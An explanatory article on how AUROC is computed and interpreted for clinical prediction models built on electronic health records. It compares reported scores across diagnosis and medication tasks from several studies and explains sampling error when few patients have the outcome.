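# Comparing Clinical Prediction Models by AUROC Across Diagnoses and Medications in Electronic Health Records

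## What AUROC measures in a clinical prediction task

A clinical prediction model is a statistical formula or machine-learning system that estimates how likely a patient is to have a disease or a later event, such as a readmission, a new prescription or death. Many of these models learn from electronic health records (EHRs), the digital records that hospitals and clinics keep of patients' diagnoses, medications, tests, procedures and visits. Researchers commonly evaluate them by the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). This is the probability that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient who has the outcome than to a randomly chosen patient who does not, with ties counting as half. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5 on average, and a model that scores every patient with the outcome above every patient without it has an AUROC of 1.

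Researchers now compute AUROC for dozens or even thousands of questions at once, and the results within one study often range from near 0.5 to near 1. Each AUROC depends on both the model and the question, and a short name like "kidney injury" leaves out parts of the question.

### From a record to a prediction task

A model receives an EHR as a long list of dated events, each with a code for a test, drug, diagnosis or procedure and sometimes a measured value. *Rethinking How We Evaluate Methodological Progress in Health AI* (Pollet and McDermott, 2026) compared twelve models on two public collections of such records. The larger one, MIMIC-IV, holds 881 million events for 364,627 patients, about 2,400 per patient, with a vocabulary of 148,193 codes. The smaller one, NWICU, covers 25,923 patients. Nine in ten NWICU patients spent time in an intensive care unit (ICU), compared with fewer than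 one in five in MIMIC-IV.

A prediction task turns this list into a yes-or-no question by defining four things. The cohort is the set of patients the question is about. The index time is the moment of prediction, and the model may use only what happened before it. The horizon is the period after the index time in which the event counts. The label is the recorded outcome used as the right answer, often just the presence of a code. Patients with the recorded event inside the horizon are positives, the rest of the cohort are negatives, and the prevalence is the share of positives.

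Predicting acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function, is a typical diagnosis task. In Pollet and McDermott's version, the cohort is ICU patients, the index time is 24 hours after ICU admission, and the horizon is 48 hours. For tasks of this kind, they exclude, where appropriate, patients who are already in the state the model is meant to predict. Among the MIMIC-IV patients held back from training, 547 cases were positive, a prevalence of 9.0%.

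The medication tasks have the same structure. One of them, on NWICU, uses the same 24-hour index time and 48-hour horizon, but its label is the start of a vasopressor, a drug that raises dangerously low blood pressure. It has 83 positives, a prevalence of 4.9%. Unlike kidney injury, which is a state of the patient as far as the staff measured and recorded it, a vasopressor start is a clinician's decision.

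Researchers can generate such tasks automatically. Pollet and McDermott also drew event codes and horizons at random, which produced questions such as whether a heparin injection will appear in the record within three days. With vocabularies of this size, the number of possible tasks is practically unlimited.

Small details of a task definition can change which patients a model is tested on. *ACES* (Xu, Gallifant and colleagues, 2024) introduces a configuration language for defining tasks exactly, and its worked example is predicting death in hospital. For each hospital admission, the model receives everything in the record up to 24 hours after admission. The admission is included only if that record contains at least five events and the patient is still alive and in hospital 48 hours after admission. The label is 1 if the patient then dies in hospital and 0 if they are discharged. The 48-hour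 condition excludes everyone who died or went home in the first two days, so a score on this task doesn't reflect how well the model performs on them.

Published papers often leave out details of this sort. Xu and colleagues cite an attempt to rebuild the cohorts of earlier studies on MIMIC-III, the predecessor of MIMIC-IV. More than half the time, the descriptions were too sparse to rebuild the cohort reliably, and many of the rebuilt cohorts differed in size from the originals, by up to 25%. Two papers reporting an AUROC for "in-hospital mortality" may well have tested their models on different kinds of patients.

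### Thresholds and the ROC curve

From the record up to the index time, a model produces a score for each patient, usually an estimated probability between 0 and 1. A hospital that wants to act on the scores has to choose a threshold and flag every patient at or above it. Two proportions then describe the result:

Sensitivity = true positives / (true positives + false negatives)

Specificity = true negatives / (true negatives + false positives)

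Sensitivity is thus the share of positives that the threshold catches, and specificity is the share of negatives that it leaves alone.

Take seven patients. Three are positives, with scores of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, and four are negatives, with scores of 0.7, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1. A threshold of 0.5 flags the patients at 0.9, 0.7 and 0.6. That catches two of the three positives (sensitivity 2/3) and spares three of the four negatives (specificity 3/4). A lower threshold would catch the third positive as well, at the price of more false alarms. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve displays this trade for every possible threshold at once, with sensitivity on the vertical axis and 1 − specificity, the share of negatives flagged, on the horizontal axis. For the seven patients it passes through these points:

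| Threshold | Patient newly flagged | Sensitivity | 1 − specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| above 0.9 | none | 0 | 0 |
| 0.9 | positive | 1/3 | 0 |
| 0.7 | negative | 1/3 | 1/4 |
| 0.6 | positive | 2/3 | 1/4 |
| 0.4 | negative | 2/3 | 1/2 |
| 0.3 | positive | 1 | 1/2 |
| 0.2 | negative | 1 | 3/4 |
| 0.1 | negative | 1 | 1 |

The ROC curve is a staircase that rises by 1/3 for each positive and moves right by 1/4 for each negative. The region under it consists of four columns, each 1/4 wide, with heights of 1/3, 2/3, 1 and 1, so the total area is 0.75.

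### AUROC as a count of pairs

Counting pairs gives the same 0.75 without a drawing. Three positives and four negatives make twelve pairs of one positive and one negative. The positive at 0.9 outscores all four negatives, the one at 0.6 outscores three, and the one at 0.3 outscores two, so the positive scores higher in 9 of the 12 pairs, or 0.75. The two methods agree because each column under the staircase belongs to one negative, and its height is the share of positives that score above that negative. The average height is therefore the share of all pairs in which the positive scores higher.

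In general, if S⁺ is the score of a random positive and S⁻ the score of a random negative,

AUROC = Pr(S⁺ > S⁻) + ½ Pr(S⁺ = S⁻).

The second term counts each tie as half, which is what breaking ties at random would give on average. A model that gives every patient the same score ties on every pair, so its AUROC is exactly 0.5.

Medicine got this interpretation of the curve largely from Hanley and McNeil (1982), who wrote *The Meaning and Use of the Area under a Receiver Operating Characteristic* for radiologists and credited the mathematics to others. Green and Swets had proved the result for experiments in which an observer sees two stimuli and must pick the one that contains a signal. Bamber had then noticed that the probability of a correct pick is the quantity behind the Wilcoxon (or Mann–Whitney) test, a standard way to check whether values in one group tend to exceed those in another.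 The proof doesn't assume any particular distribution of scores, so it applies to EHR models, whose scores may not follow a bell curve.

In Hanley and McNeil's example, one reader rated CT scans from 109 patients with neurological problems on a five-point scale from "definitely normal" to "definitely abnormal". Of these patients, 51 had disease and 58 did not, so pairing each diseased patient with each patient without disease gives 2,958 pairs. The diseased patient's scan got the higher rating in 2,487 pairs and the lower one in 161, and the other 310 were ties. Counting each tie as half gives an AUROC of 2,642 out of 2,958, or 0.893, with a standard error of 0.032. A smooth curve fitted to the same ratings gave 0.911. The two values differ because the reader could not express finer differences in suspicion on a five-point scale.

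The same calculation applies to the kidney injury task on MIMIC-IV, where 547 positives and roughly 5,500 negatives make about three million pairs. The best model in Pollet and McDermott's comparison, a set of decision trees called MEDS-Tab-large, reached an AUROC of 0.858, so it ranked the patient with kidney injury higher in about 86 of every 100 pairs. AUROC is calculated without choosing a threshold for classifying patients, so this figure is not the percentage of patients classified correctly.

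A model can also score below 0.5, which means that it scored negatives above positives more often than the reverse. In the same study, BEHRT, a neural network from 2019, got 0.42 on a circulatory failure task. That test had only 45 positives, few enough that chance could produce such a result.

### Two changes that leave AUROC the same

AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so any change that preserves that order, and keeps ties as ties, leaves it unchanged. For example, squaring the seven scores above turns the positives into 0.81, 0.36 and 0.09 and the negatives into 0.49, 0.16, 0.04 and 0.01. The positive still has the higher score in 9 of the 12 pairs.

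AUROC measures only discrimination, which is how well a model ranks positives above negatives. That is enough if one only wants a ranking, but it can hide a serious fault in the predicted risks. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with ADNEX, a model that estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant. ADNEX reached an AUROC of 0.91 among 894 women, 434 of whom had a malignant tumour. Doctors often use a 10% risk as the threshold for more extensive surgery. If all of the model's probabilities were divided by 100, the AUROC would still be 0.91, but no woman's predicted risk could exceed 1%, so none would reach the threshold for surgery. The division would destroy the model's calibration, which is the agreement between predicted risks and observed event rates.

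The second change is to include ten copies of each of the four negatives, which lowers prevalence from 3 in 7 (43%) to 3 in 43 (7%). There are now 120 pairs, and the positive scores higher in 90 of them, so AUROC is still 0.75. The ROC curve also stays the same, because sensitivity is calculated only from positives and specificity only from negatives. *The clinical meaning of the area under a receiver operating characteristic curve* (Parodi, Verda and colleagues, 2022) describes the area as independent of the proportion of diseased people in the sample. Other measures do change. At a threshold of 0.5, for example, the share of flagged patients who are positive falls from two in three to one in six.

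A change in prevalence leaves AUROC unchanged as long as the distribution of scores within the positives, and within the negatives, stays the same. Copying patients meets this condition, but real cohorts seldom differ only in prevalence. Adding four healthy people whom the model scores at 0.05, for example, would lower prevalence from 3 in 7 to 3 in 11. The positive patient would have the higher score in all twelve new pairs, bringing the total to 21 of 24 pairs. AUROC would therefore rise from 0.75 to 0.875, although the model and its scores for the original patients had not changed.

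A difference in prevalence can matter when comparing AUROCs from two hospitals, even though AUROC does not depend directly on prevalence. In Pollet and McDermott's cohorts, the prevalence of acute kidney injury was 9.0% in MIMIC-IV and 4.1% in NWICU. The difference would be irrelevant only if a model's scores had the same distribution in both cohorts among patients with acute kidney injury, and likewise among patients without it. This is not guaranteed, because the patients, codes and recording practices differ.

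### Where "acceptable" and "excellent" come from

Papers often describe an AUROC with a word such as "acceptable" or "excellent". These labels usually come from *Applied Logistic Regression*, a textbook by David Hosmer and Stanley Lemeshow, joined by Rodney Sturdivant for the 2013 edition. *An Overview of the Assessment of Logistic Regression Models*, by Shang, Robinson and Wulff, reproduces the textbook's scale as general guidelines: below 0.7 is poor, 0.7 to 0.8 is acceptable, 0.8 to 0.9 is excellent, and 0.9 or more is outstanding.

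Other authors use the same cut points with different labels. *Comparative Evaluation of PRISM III, PIM 2, and PELOD Scores*, a 2026 paper on predicting death in a children's intensive care unit in India, labels an AUROC of 0.80 or above "good" and 0.90 or above "excellent". A model with an AUROC of 0.85 is therefore "good" by the paper's scale, although the textbook calls it "excellent".

Some authors change the cut points too. *Cross-classified Multilevel Analysis of Individual Heterogeneity and Discriminatory Accuracy (MAIHDA)* studies how much hospitals differ in deaths after a heart attack. It uses an AUROC to express the size of those differences and labels anything above 0.72 "very large", though the textbook would call 0.72 acceptable. The paper states that the proposed values rest on its authors' own experience and that different outcomes and contexts may need different standards.

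None of the boundaries in these scales is based on anything about patients. The textbook scale uses the same round tenths as cut points whether the event is a readmission or a death, and whether a false alarm leads to a blood test or an operation. Van Calster and colleagues therefore argue that no AUROC threshold can establish that a model is useful. In the ovarian case, the 10% risk threshold means accepting up to nine unnecessary extensive operations for each malignant tumour treated. That judgement would be the same whether ADNEX had an AUROC of 0.75 or 0.95, so readers cannot infer it from the AUROC.

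## How scores spread across diagnoses and medications

A hospital stay usually ends with a list of diagnosis codes. Researchers can make each code a separate prediction task, so one model can have hundreds of AUROCs.

### From codes to hundreds of tasks

Many EHRs record diagnoses with codes from the ICD-10, the tenth revision of the International Classification of Diseases. The codes grow more specific from left to right. The first letter roughly gives the chapter (E for endocrine, nutritional and metabolic diseases), the first three characters name a disease (E11 is type 2 diabetes), and later characters add details such as complications. In a benchmark of 1,428 codes, a hospital stay with 12 of them has 12 positive labels and 1,416 negative ones. A negative label means only that nobody recorded the code. Drug codes are turned into labels in the same way.

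The model then has to produce a score for every patient on every task. The most direct method is to fit a separate model for each task. Pollet and McDermott did this for their twelve models on 40 tasks, producing 480 AUROCs. This method is slow. On the randomly generated MIMIC-IV tasks, their best model took about 17 hours of training per task. At that rate, training on 1,428 tasks one after another would take almost three years.

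Studies with hundreds of tasks therefore tend to train one model for all of them. The model may have a separate output for each code, so one pass over the record yields every score. It may be a language model that receives the task as a written question. Or it may generate possible futures for the patient, and researchers count how often the event occurs in them.

### Discharge diagnoses after an emergency visit

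In *Retrieval-Augmented Multimodal Language Model with Heterogeneous Evidence Integration for Clinical Prognosis*, Shafiq, Dang and colleagues (2026) tested PRISM, a model based on the written-question method, on a benchmark called MDS-ED. The benchmark has 1,443 tasks, 1,428 of them diagnoses, and draws on 129,095 emergency department visits by 71,098 patients in MIMIC-IV. Every visit has an electrocardiogram (ECG), at least one laboratory result and a complete set of discharge codes, so the benchmark excludes patients who went home without tests.

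The index time is 90 minutes after arrival. The label for a diagnosis task is positive if the code appears among the discharge diagnoses, which staff assign at the end of the stay. Models receive the ECG and 470 variables covering demographics, body measurements, vital signs and laboratory results, but not the patient's earlier medications or the complaint recorded on arrival.

PRISM feeds this material to MedGemma-4B, a medical language model with four billion parameters. Separate encoders turn the 470 variables, the current ECG and any recent earlier ECGs into short sequences of vectors, which the language model processes alongside text. Two more sequences summarise the three training visits with the closest records and the three with the closest ECGs. The prompt also lists abnormal findings in words and ends with a question, such as whether the patient will be diagnosed with atrial fibrillation.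 Only this question changes between tasks. The score is the probability that the model assigns to "Yes" rather than "No".

For each task, the researchers kept every positive among the test visits and drew an equal number of negatives at random. After they dropped visits without a usable ECG, an average of about 177 records per diagnosis remained. Drawing negatives at random, like copying them, changes the prevalence but does not change the AUROC on average.

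PRISM's mean AUROC over the diagnosis tasks was 0.862. Its means were higher on the other tasks, at 0.929 for six kinds of sudden deterioration, 0.918 for two intensive care tasks and 0.928 for death within seven different periods. Shafiq and colleagues also obtained scores from PRISM through a small classifier attached to the language model, and the mean for diagnoses was nearly the same (0.861). With the classifier, 506 diagnoses reached 0.90 or more, 613 fell between 0.80 and 0.90, 260 between 0.70 and 0.80, and 49 below 0.70.

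PRISM's mean AUROC of 0.862 is partly due to extra input. It received vital signs and ECGs from the 96 hours before arrival. Two earlier systems, MDS-ED's own model and UniPACT, did not, and they had mean diagnosis AUROCs of 0.826 and 0.840. When the researchers retrained PRISM without the extra history, its average over the four groups of tasks fell from 0.909 to 0.890, about level with MDS-ED's model (0.889) and UniPACT (0.894).

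The next table gives PRISM's scores by ICD-10 chapter, using the "Yes" probability. The chapter counts add up to 1,427, one fewer than the stated total.

| ICD-10 chapter | Codes | Mean AUROC | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pregnancy and childbirth (O) | 3 | 0.983 | 0.948–1.000 |
| Infectious diseases (A) | 15 | 0.919 | 0.849–0.984 |
| Blood and immune disorders (D) | 50 | 0.895 | 0.660–1.000 |
| Circulatory system (I) | 181 | 0.890 | 0.713–1.000 |
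| Poisoning and toxic effects (T) | 43 | 0.889 | 0.632–0.989 |
| Neoplasms (C) | 48 | 0.889 | 0.280–1.000 |
| External causes: transport accidents (V) | 38 | 0.884 | 0.738–0.970 |
| Factors influencing health (Z) | 166 | 0.879 | 0.509–1.000 |
| Infectious and parasitic diseases (B) | 37 | 0.877 | 0.738–0.984 |
| External causes: falls and other accidents (W) | 11 | 0.873 | 0.778–0.971 |
| Endocrine, nutritional, metabolic (E) | 107 | 0.870 | 0.688–1.000 |
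| Skin (L) | 25 | 0.868 | 0.656–0.984 |
| Digestive system (K) | 119 | 0.867 | 0.694–1.000 |
| Genitourinary system (N) | 39 | 0.866 | 0.673–0.995 |
| Other external causes (Y) | 27 | 0.858 | 0.743–0.992 |
| Respiratory system (J) | 71 | 0.852 | 0.509–0.991 |
| Injury (S) | 43 | 0.852 | 0.632–0.988 |
| Nervous system (G) | 67 | 0.843 | 0.616–0.974 |
| Mental and behavioural (F) | 71 | 0.841 | 0.510–0.998 |
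| Congenital malformations (Q) | 3 | 0.841 | 0.784–0.922 |
| Symptoms and abnormal findings (R) | 171 | 0.824 | 0.509–0.996 |
| Eye and ear (H) | 24 | 0.823 | 0.631–0.951 |
| Musculoskeletal system (M) | 68 | 0.804 | 0.420–1.000 |

The chapter means vary less than the individual scores. Excluding pregnancy, which has three codes, the means range from 0.80 to 0.92, while individual scores within the circulatory chapter alone range from 0.71 to 1.00. A diagnosis's chapter is therefore a poor predictor of its AUROC. The most extreme values, such as 0.28 for one neoplasm code, may well come from codes with very few positive cases.

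Shafiq and colleagues attribute the ordering to laboratory tests. They say PRISM does best in chapters where a specific abnormal result points directly to the disease, such as pregnancy, infections and circulatory disorders. It does worse on symptoms and musculoskeletal problems, where the useful information is in how the patient looks, moves and describes the complaint. Their explanation is consistent with one of their experiments, in which removing the encoder for the 470 variables lowered PRISM's overall average by 0.022, with the largest drop on the diagnosis tasks.

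This explanation does not fit the whole table, though. Blood tests cannot detect a transport accident, yet those codes average 0.884, above the endocrine and metabolic chapter (0.870), which includes diabetes and other diseases that doctors diagnose from blood tests. For pregnancy, age and sex alone rule out most of the negatives. The researchers attribute the low scores for musculoskeletal diagnoses to a lack of laboratory evidence, but elsewhere they note that PRISM improved on MDS-ED's model most in this chapter (by 6.3%) and suggest that these diagnoses draw strongly on laboratory measurements. They did not measure how much laboratory results contribute to each chapter, so their explanation is plausible but untested.

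### Risks from simulated futures

Comet, a family of models from the EHR company Epic and its partners, produces its scores by simulation. In *Generative Medical Event Models Improve with Scale*, Waxler, Blazek and colleagues (2025) used records of 118 million patients from Epic Cosmos, which pools de-identified records from 310 health systems, and set aside a tenth of the patients for testing. They converted the records into sequences of tokens for diagnoses, laboratory results, drug orders, procedures, visits and the passage of time, and trained Comet to predict the next token. The largest version, Comet-L, has one billion parameters.

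To estimate a risk, the researchers give Comet a patient's history up to the index time and let it generate the next event, then the one after that, and so on. They repeat this many times, typically between 20 and 80, and count:

Predicted risk = timelines with the event / (timelines with the event + timelines that reach the horizon without it)

For example, if a stroke occurs in 12 of 80 complete timelines, the predicted risk is 15%. The same timelines also give the risk of kidney disease or a heart attack without further training.

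Estimating risk by counting generated timelines can lower AUROC for rare diseases. With 60 timelines, every score is a multiple of 1/60, and a patient with a 1% risk under the model has about a 55% chance of scoring exactly zero. Many positives and negatives therefore tie at zero, and each tied pair counts as only half a correct ranking. Waxler and colleagues found that AUROC rose as they generated more timelines, especially for rare new diseases, with gains levelling off to varying degrees beyond about 64.

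They evaluated Comet on 78 tasks. The appendix tables give AUROCs for 62 of them:

| Patients and outcome | Tasks | AUROC of Comet-L |
|---|---|---|
| Type 2 diabetes: complications and later blood sugar | 14 | 0.736–0.914 |
| High blood pressure: heart attack, stroke, arterial and kidney disease | 10 | 0.771–0.889 |
| High blood lipids: heart disease, arterial disease and stroke | 8 | 0.809–0.925 |
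| Chronic disease: an acute episode within two years | 5 | 0.827–0.913 |
| General outpatients: a first diagnosis within two years | 6 | 0.782–0.921 |
| Nine liver, bile duct, gallbladder and pancreas diseases: which one | 9 | 0.594–0.873 |
| Nine rheumatic diseases: which one | 9 | 0.663–0.791 |
| Patients leaving hospital: readmission within 30 days | 1 | 0.770 |

The highest score, 0.925, was for predicting a heart failure code within a year among patients treated for high blood lipids, 20% of whom were positive. Comet-L scored 0.891 at predicting a first heart failure diagnosis in general outpatients. For that task, the researchers excluded anyone who already had the diagnosis, and only 1.3% of the remaining patients were positive.

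The lowest scores come from tasks in which the negatives resemble the positives. For each of the two groups of nine diseases, the researchers selected patients who later received one of the nine diagnoses. They tested whether Comet could identify the patients with a particular diagnosis, using only information from before the visit at which it was first recorded. The AUROC was 0.594 for acute pancreatitis, which comes on suddenly, and 0.873 for alcoholic liver disease, which develops over years.

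On these 18 tasks, models trained separately for each disease scored between 0.438 and 0.609, far below Comet-L. These models were trained on patients with a much wider set of diagnoses than the test patients had, so we can't tell from this comparison how well they would score if trained to distinguish, for example, lupus from other rheumatic diseases. For first diagnoses in general outpatients, where the training and test patients were similar, separately trained models beat Comet-L on five of the six tasks.

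### First diagnoses over a lifetime

Delphi-2M predicts about as many diagnoses as MDS-ED but uses far less information about each person. Shmatko, Jung and colleagues trained it on 402,799 participants in UK Biobank, a large British research cohort (*Learning the natural history of human disease with generative transformers*, *Nature*, 2025). Its inputs are a person's sex, the age at which each earlier disease was first recorded, and coarse categories for body mass index, smoking and drinking. They do not include laboratory results or prescriptions.

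Delphi-2M can generate futures as Comet does, but its AUROCs don't depend on simulation. After each event in a person's history, the model outputs a daily rate λ for each of 1,256 diagnoses and for death. If the rate stays constant, the risk within t days is

1 − exp(−λt).

A rate of 0.00003 per day, for instance, means a risk of about 1.1% within a year. A higher rate always means a higher risk, so the researchers could rank people by the rates directly.

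The Delphi-2M study calculated AUROC differently from the other studies. For each disease, it divided people aged 50 to 80 by sex and five-year age group, computed an AUROC within each group and averaged the results. Ranking an 80-year-old above a 50-year-old therefore does little to raise Delphi-2M's score.

The researchers had enough cases to score 906 diagnoses in men and 957 in women. The average AUROC was about 0.76, and 97% of the diagnoses scored above 0.5. Death was among the easiest events to predict, at 0.97. These figures use everything recorded before the event, including diagnoses from the preceding weeks, when a person may already have been acutely ill or undergoing tests. When the researchers used only information recorded at least ten years before the event, the average fell to 0.70.

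Shmatko and colleagues also tested Delphi-2M in a way that resembles actual forecasting. They used each participant's history up to one date, skipped a year and predicted the diagnoses of the following year. The average AUROC was 0.69, compared with 0.67 when they applied the same procedure, without retraining the model, to Danish registry data covering 1.93 million people. The standard deviation across diseases was 0.09 in both tests, so AUROC varied much more between diseases than between the two countries.

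### Four questions about a medication

Predicting a medication can mean predicting whether an order for it will appear, whether the patient will start it for the first time, which of several drugs a doctor will choose, or whether the patient will stop taking it. These tasks need different cohorts, and the AUROC for one does not indicate how well a model would perform on the others.

The next order of a drug is the easiest event to define, because any new record of the drug counts, including a repeat for someone who already takes it. Five of the random tasks that Pollet and McDermott generated predict this event. Predicting a first start requires a cohort of patients who are not yet on the treatment. Three of the expert-written tasks are meant to capture first starts among NWICU patients who have been in intensive care for 24 hours. All eight tasks appear below, with the mean score across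 the twelve models and the scores of the worst and best models.

| Event | Data | Horizon | Prevalence | Mean of 12 models | Worst to best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order: oral potassium chloride | NWICU | 14 days | 22.8% | 0.704 | 0.549–0.788 |
| Order: intravenous magnesium sulfate | NWICU | 14 days | 22.8% | 0.729 | 0.561–0.805 |
| Order: heparin injection | NWICU | 3 days | 8.9% | 0.742 | 0.550–0.859 |
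| Infusion: phenylephrine | MIMIC-IV | 180 days | 2.6% | 0.883 | 0.630–0.954 |
| Infusion: acetaminophen | MIMIC-IV | 2 days | 3.0% | 0.919 | 0.598–0.978 |
| Start: sedation | NWICU | 48 hours | 6.4% | 0.702 | 0.490–0.801 |
| Start: broad-spectrum antibiotic | NWICU | 48 hours | 4.5% | 0.703 | 0.534–0.796 |
| Start: vasopressor | NWICU | 48 hours | 4.9% | 0.714 | 0.483–0.830 |

The models score higher on infusion tasks than on other drug-order tasks, but this difference probably has more to do with the data collections and their patients than with the drugs. Both infusion tasks come from MIMIC-IV and all three order tasks from NWICU, and the same gap appears between the two collections on tasks unrelated to drugs. Over all ten random tasks, the twelve models average about 0.89 on MIMIC-IV and 0.76 on NWICU, and the medication tasks are close to these averages in both collections.

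The twelve-model mean also understates the performance a hospital should expect from a good model, because it includes BEHRT, which came last on all eight tasks. The best model for each task scored 0.79 to 0.86 on the NWICU orders, 0.95 to 0.98 on the infusions and 0.80 to 0.83 on the starts.

Two of the deterioration outcomes in MDS-ED are first-start tasks. PRISM scored 0.925 for starting a vasopressor and 0.929 for starting an inotrope, a drug that strengthens the heartbeat. The inotrope result is based on only 27 test records, and its 95% confidence interval is 0.81 to 1.00.

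Comet can generate drug orders too, but Waxler and colleagues scored them differently. They gave it a patient's history up to the start of a visit and compared the drugs it generated with those actually ordered. They measured AUPRC, the area under a curve of precision (the share of predicted orders that were correct) against recall (the share of actual orders that Comet predicted). Comet-L reached 0.251 for office visits, 0.536 for emergency visits and 0.616 for hospital admissions. Repeating drugs from the patient's past gave 0.075, 0.170 and 0.320. These figures can't be compared with AUROCs, because an AUPRC of 0.25 can be far better than chance when each drug is rare, but the same AUROC would be much worse than chance.

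The choice among drugs is harder to isolate, because a model can get a high AUROC by recognising the disease. Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients have diabetes, and 20 of those 100 receive drug A. A model gives every patient with diabetes the same score and everyone else a lower one. Each of the 20 positives outscores the 900 patients without diabetes and ties with the other 80 who have it. Since ties count as half, the AUROC is (900 + 40) / 980, or 0.96, although the scores contain no information about why a doctor would pick drug A over drug B. If the cohort contains only the 100 patients with diabetes, the same scores give an AUROC of 0.5. Testing whether a model predicts the choice of drug therefore requires negatives who received a different drug for the same condition.

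When the task is to predict whether patients will stop a treatment, the cohort consists of patients who already take the drug. Patients are usually labeled as having stopped when an expected record is missing, such as a new prescription within 90 days of the last one running out. Allowing a shorter gap labels more patients as having stopped. A patient who moves to another clinic can look the same in the records as one who has stopped. MDS-ED and the tasks of Pollet and McDermott don't cover stopping a drug or choosing between drugs, so their medication scores apply only to orders and starts.

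### The scores side by side

| Study | Task type | Tasks | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shafiq and colleagues (PRISM) | Discharge diagnosis after an emergency visit | 1,428 | 0.280–1.000, mean 0.862 |
| Shafiq and colleagues (PRISM) | Start of a vasopressor or inotrope | 2 | 0.925–0.929 |
| Waxler and colleagues (Comet-L) | Later disease, acute episode or laboratory result | 43 | 0.736–0.925 |
| Waxler and colleagues (Comet-L) | One diagnosis among nine similar diseases | 18 | 0.594–0.873 |
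| Waxler and colleagues (Comet-L) | Hospital readmission | 1 | 0.770 |
| Shmatko and colleagues (Delphi-2M) | First diagnosis, within sex and age groups | 906 in men, 957 in women | mean about 0.76; 97% above 0.5 |
| Pollet and McDermott (mean of 12 models) | Drug order, NWICU | 3 | 0.704–0.742 |
| Pollet and McDermott (mean of 12 models) | Infusion, MIMIC-IV | 2 | 0.883–0.919 |
| Pollet and McDermott (mean of 12 models) | Drug start in intensive care, NWICU | 3 | 0.702–0.714 |

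These rows do not rank the models, or diagnoses against medications. Only one event, starting a vasopressor, appears in two studies. PRISM scored 0.925 on it, while the twelve models averaged 0.714. Comparing PRISM with the best of the twelve (0.830) instead of their average cuts the gap from 0.21 to 0.095. The remaining gap could come from the models, but the patients also differ. PRISM was tested on everyone who came to an emergency department and had an ECG and a blood test, many of whom were in no danger. On NWICU, the negatives were patients who had already spent a day in intensive care.

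The diagnosis rows can't be compared directly either. Delphi-2M's 0.76 comes from comparing people of the same sex and similar age, while PRISM's 0.862 comes from comparing emergency patients of all ages and both sexes. PRISM also had laboratory results from the visit and predicted codes that staff would assign at the end of the same stay. To find out which model predicts diagnoses better, researchers would have to run both on the same patients, with the same index time, horizon and labels.

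## Sampling error when few patients have the event

An AUROC from a test set is an estimate. If the hospital had treated other patients from the same population, the same model would have got a somewhat different score. This sampling error is small for common diagnoses but large for rare ones, even in a test set with thousands of patients.

### Why the smaller class limits precision

Each positive outscores some share of the negatives, and AUROC is the average of these shares. With ten positives, it is an average of ten numbers. Adding negatives makes each share more precise, but the average still depends on which ten patients happened to have the event.

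Hanley and McNeil give a formula for the standard error (SE), the typical distance between the estimate and the AUROC that an unlimited test set would give. For a true AUROC of A, with n₊ positives and n₋ negatives,

SE = √{ [A(1 − A) + (n₊ − 1)(Q₁ − A²) + (n₋ − 1)(Q₂ − A²)] / (n₊ × n₋) }

Q₁ is the probability that two random positives both outscore one random negative, and Q₂ is the probability that one random positive outscores two random negatives. Both depend on how the scores are distributed, but the standard error turned out to be nearly the same for bell-shaped and skewed distributions. Hanley and McNeil therefore used the values for an exponential distribution, which are simple and slightly cautious:

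Q₁ = A / (2 − A)  and  Q₂ = 2A² / (1 + A)

At an AUROC of 0.85, Q₁ is 0.7391, Q₂ is 0.7811 and A² is 0.7225. With 10 positives and 10,000 negatives, the three terms in the square brackets are 0.13, 0.15 and 585.75. Dividing their sum by the 100,000 pairs gives a variance of 0.00586, so the standard error is 0.077. With 1,000 positives, the sum rises only to 602.5 but the number of pairs rises to ten million, so the standard error falls to 0.008.

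| Positives | Negatives | Standard error | Approximate 95% interval around 0.85 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 0.078 | 0.70–1.00 |
| 10 | 10,000 | 0.077 | 0.70–1.00 |
| 100 | 10,000 | 0.024 | 0.80–0.90 |
| 1,000 | 10,000 | 0.008 | 0.835–0.865 |

Increasing the number of negatives a hundredfold barely changes the first result. This is because when there are many negatives, the third term dominates and the number of negatives cancels out, leaving roughly (Q₂ − A²) / n₊ under the square root. Halving the standard error then requires four times as many positives.

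This is also why PRISM's test lost little precision by keeping only as many negatives as positives. An average diagnosis had about 88 of each, which gives a standard error of 0.028 at an AUROC of 0.86. Keeping all roughly 6,000 negatives would have lowered it to 0.025.

### Why the best and worst scores are partly chance

Suppose researchers test a model on 200 rare codes with 10 positives each, and its true AUROC is 0.85 for every code. Under the same exponential assumption, the lowest of the 200 scores would typically be near 0.6 and the highest near 0.99. Some diagnoses would seem easier to predict than others, although all 200 are equally hard. If the researchers tested the model again on new patients, the highest and lowest scores would mostly move back towards 0.85.

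Real tasks do differ in difficulty, and sampling error adds to those differences:

Observed variance = variance of the true AUROCs + average squared standard error

If the true AUROCs have a standard deviation of 0.06 and every code has 10 positives, the observed variance is 0.0036 + 0.0059 = 0.0095. The observed standard deviation is then 0.097, and more than half of the observed variance comes from sampling error.

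For PRISM, placing each of the 1,428 diagnoses at the middle of its AUROC band (below 0.60, 0.60 to 0.70, and so on) gives a rough standard deviation of about 0.08, or a variance of about 0.007. The variance from sampling error is only 0.0008 for a diagnosis with 88 positives and 88 negatives. With 12 of each, it is 0.006, nearly as large as the variance across all the diagnoses.

Some diagnoses are that rare. *Enhancing clinical decision support with physiological waveforms* (Lopez Alcaraz, Bouma and Strodthoff, 2024) introduced MDS-ED, the benchmark PRISM was tested on. Two of its diagnosis codes, primary liver cancer and bowel inflammation caused by *Clostridium difficile*, have 235 cases each in the whole dataset. The test set is one-twentieth of the data, so it should contain about 12 cases of each.

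### A perfect score from about nine deaths

For death during the hospital stay, Shafiq and colleagues report an AUROC of 1.000 with a 95% interval of 1.000 to 1.000. The "Test n" of 18 in their table counts both deaths and survivors, since the "Test n" values in each group of tasks add up to the group's total number of positive and negative records. The 18 records are therefore about nine deaths and nine survivors. Another task with 18 records, the start of ECMO (a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body), fits this reading. Its AUROC of 0.9383 is 76/81, and nine positives and nine negatives make 81 pairs.

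Lopez Alcaraz and colleagues count 99 deaths in hospital but 816 within 24 hours in the whole dataset, so the in-hospital label probably misses most of the deaths it should include.

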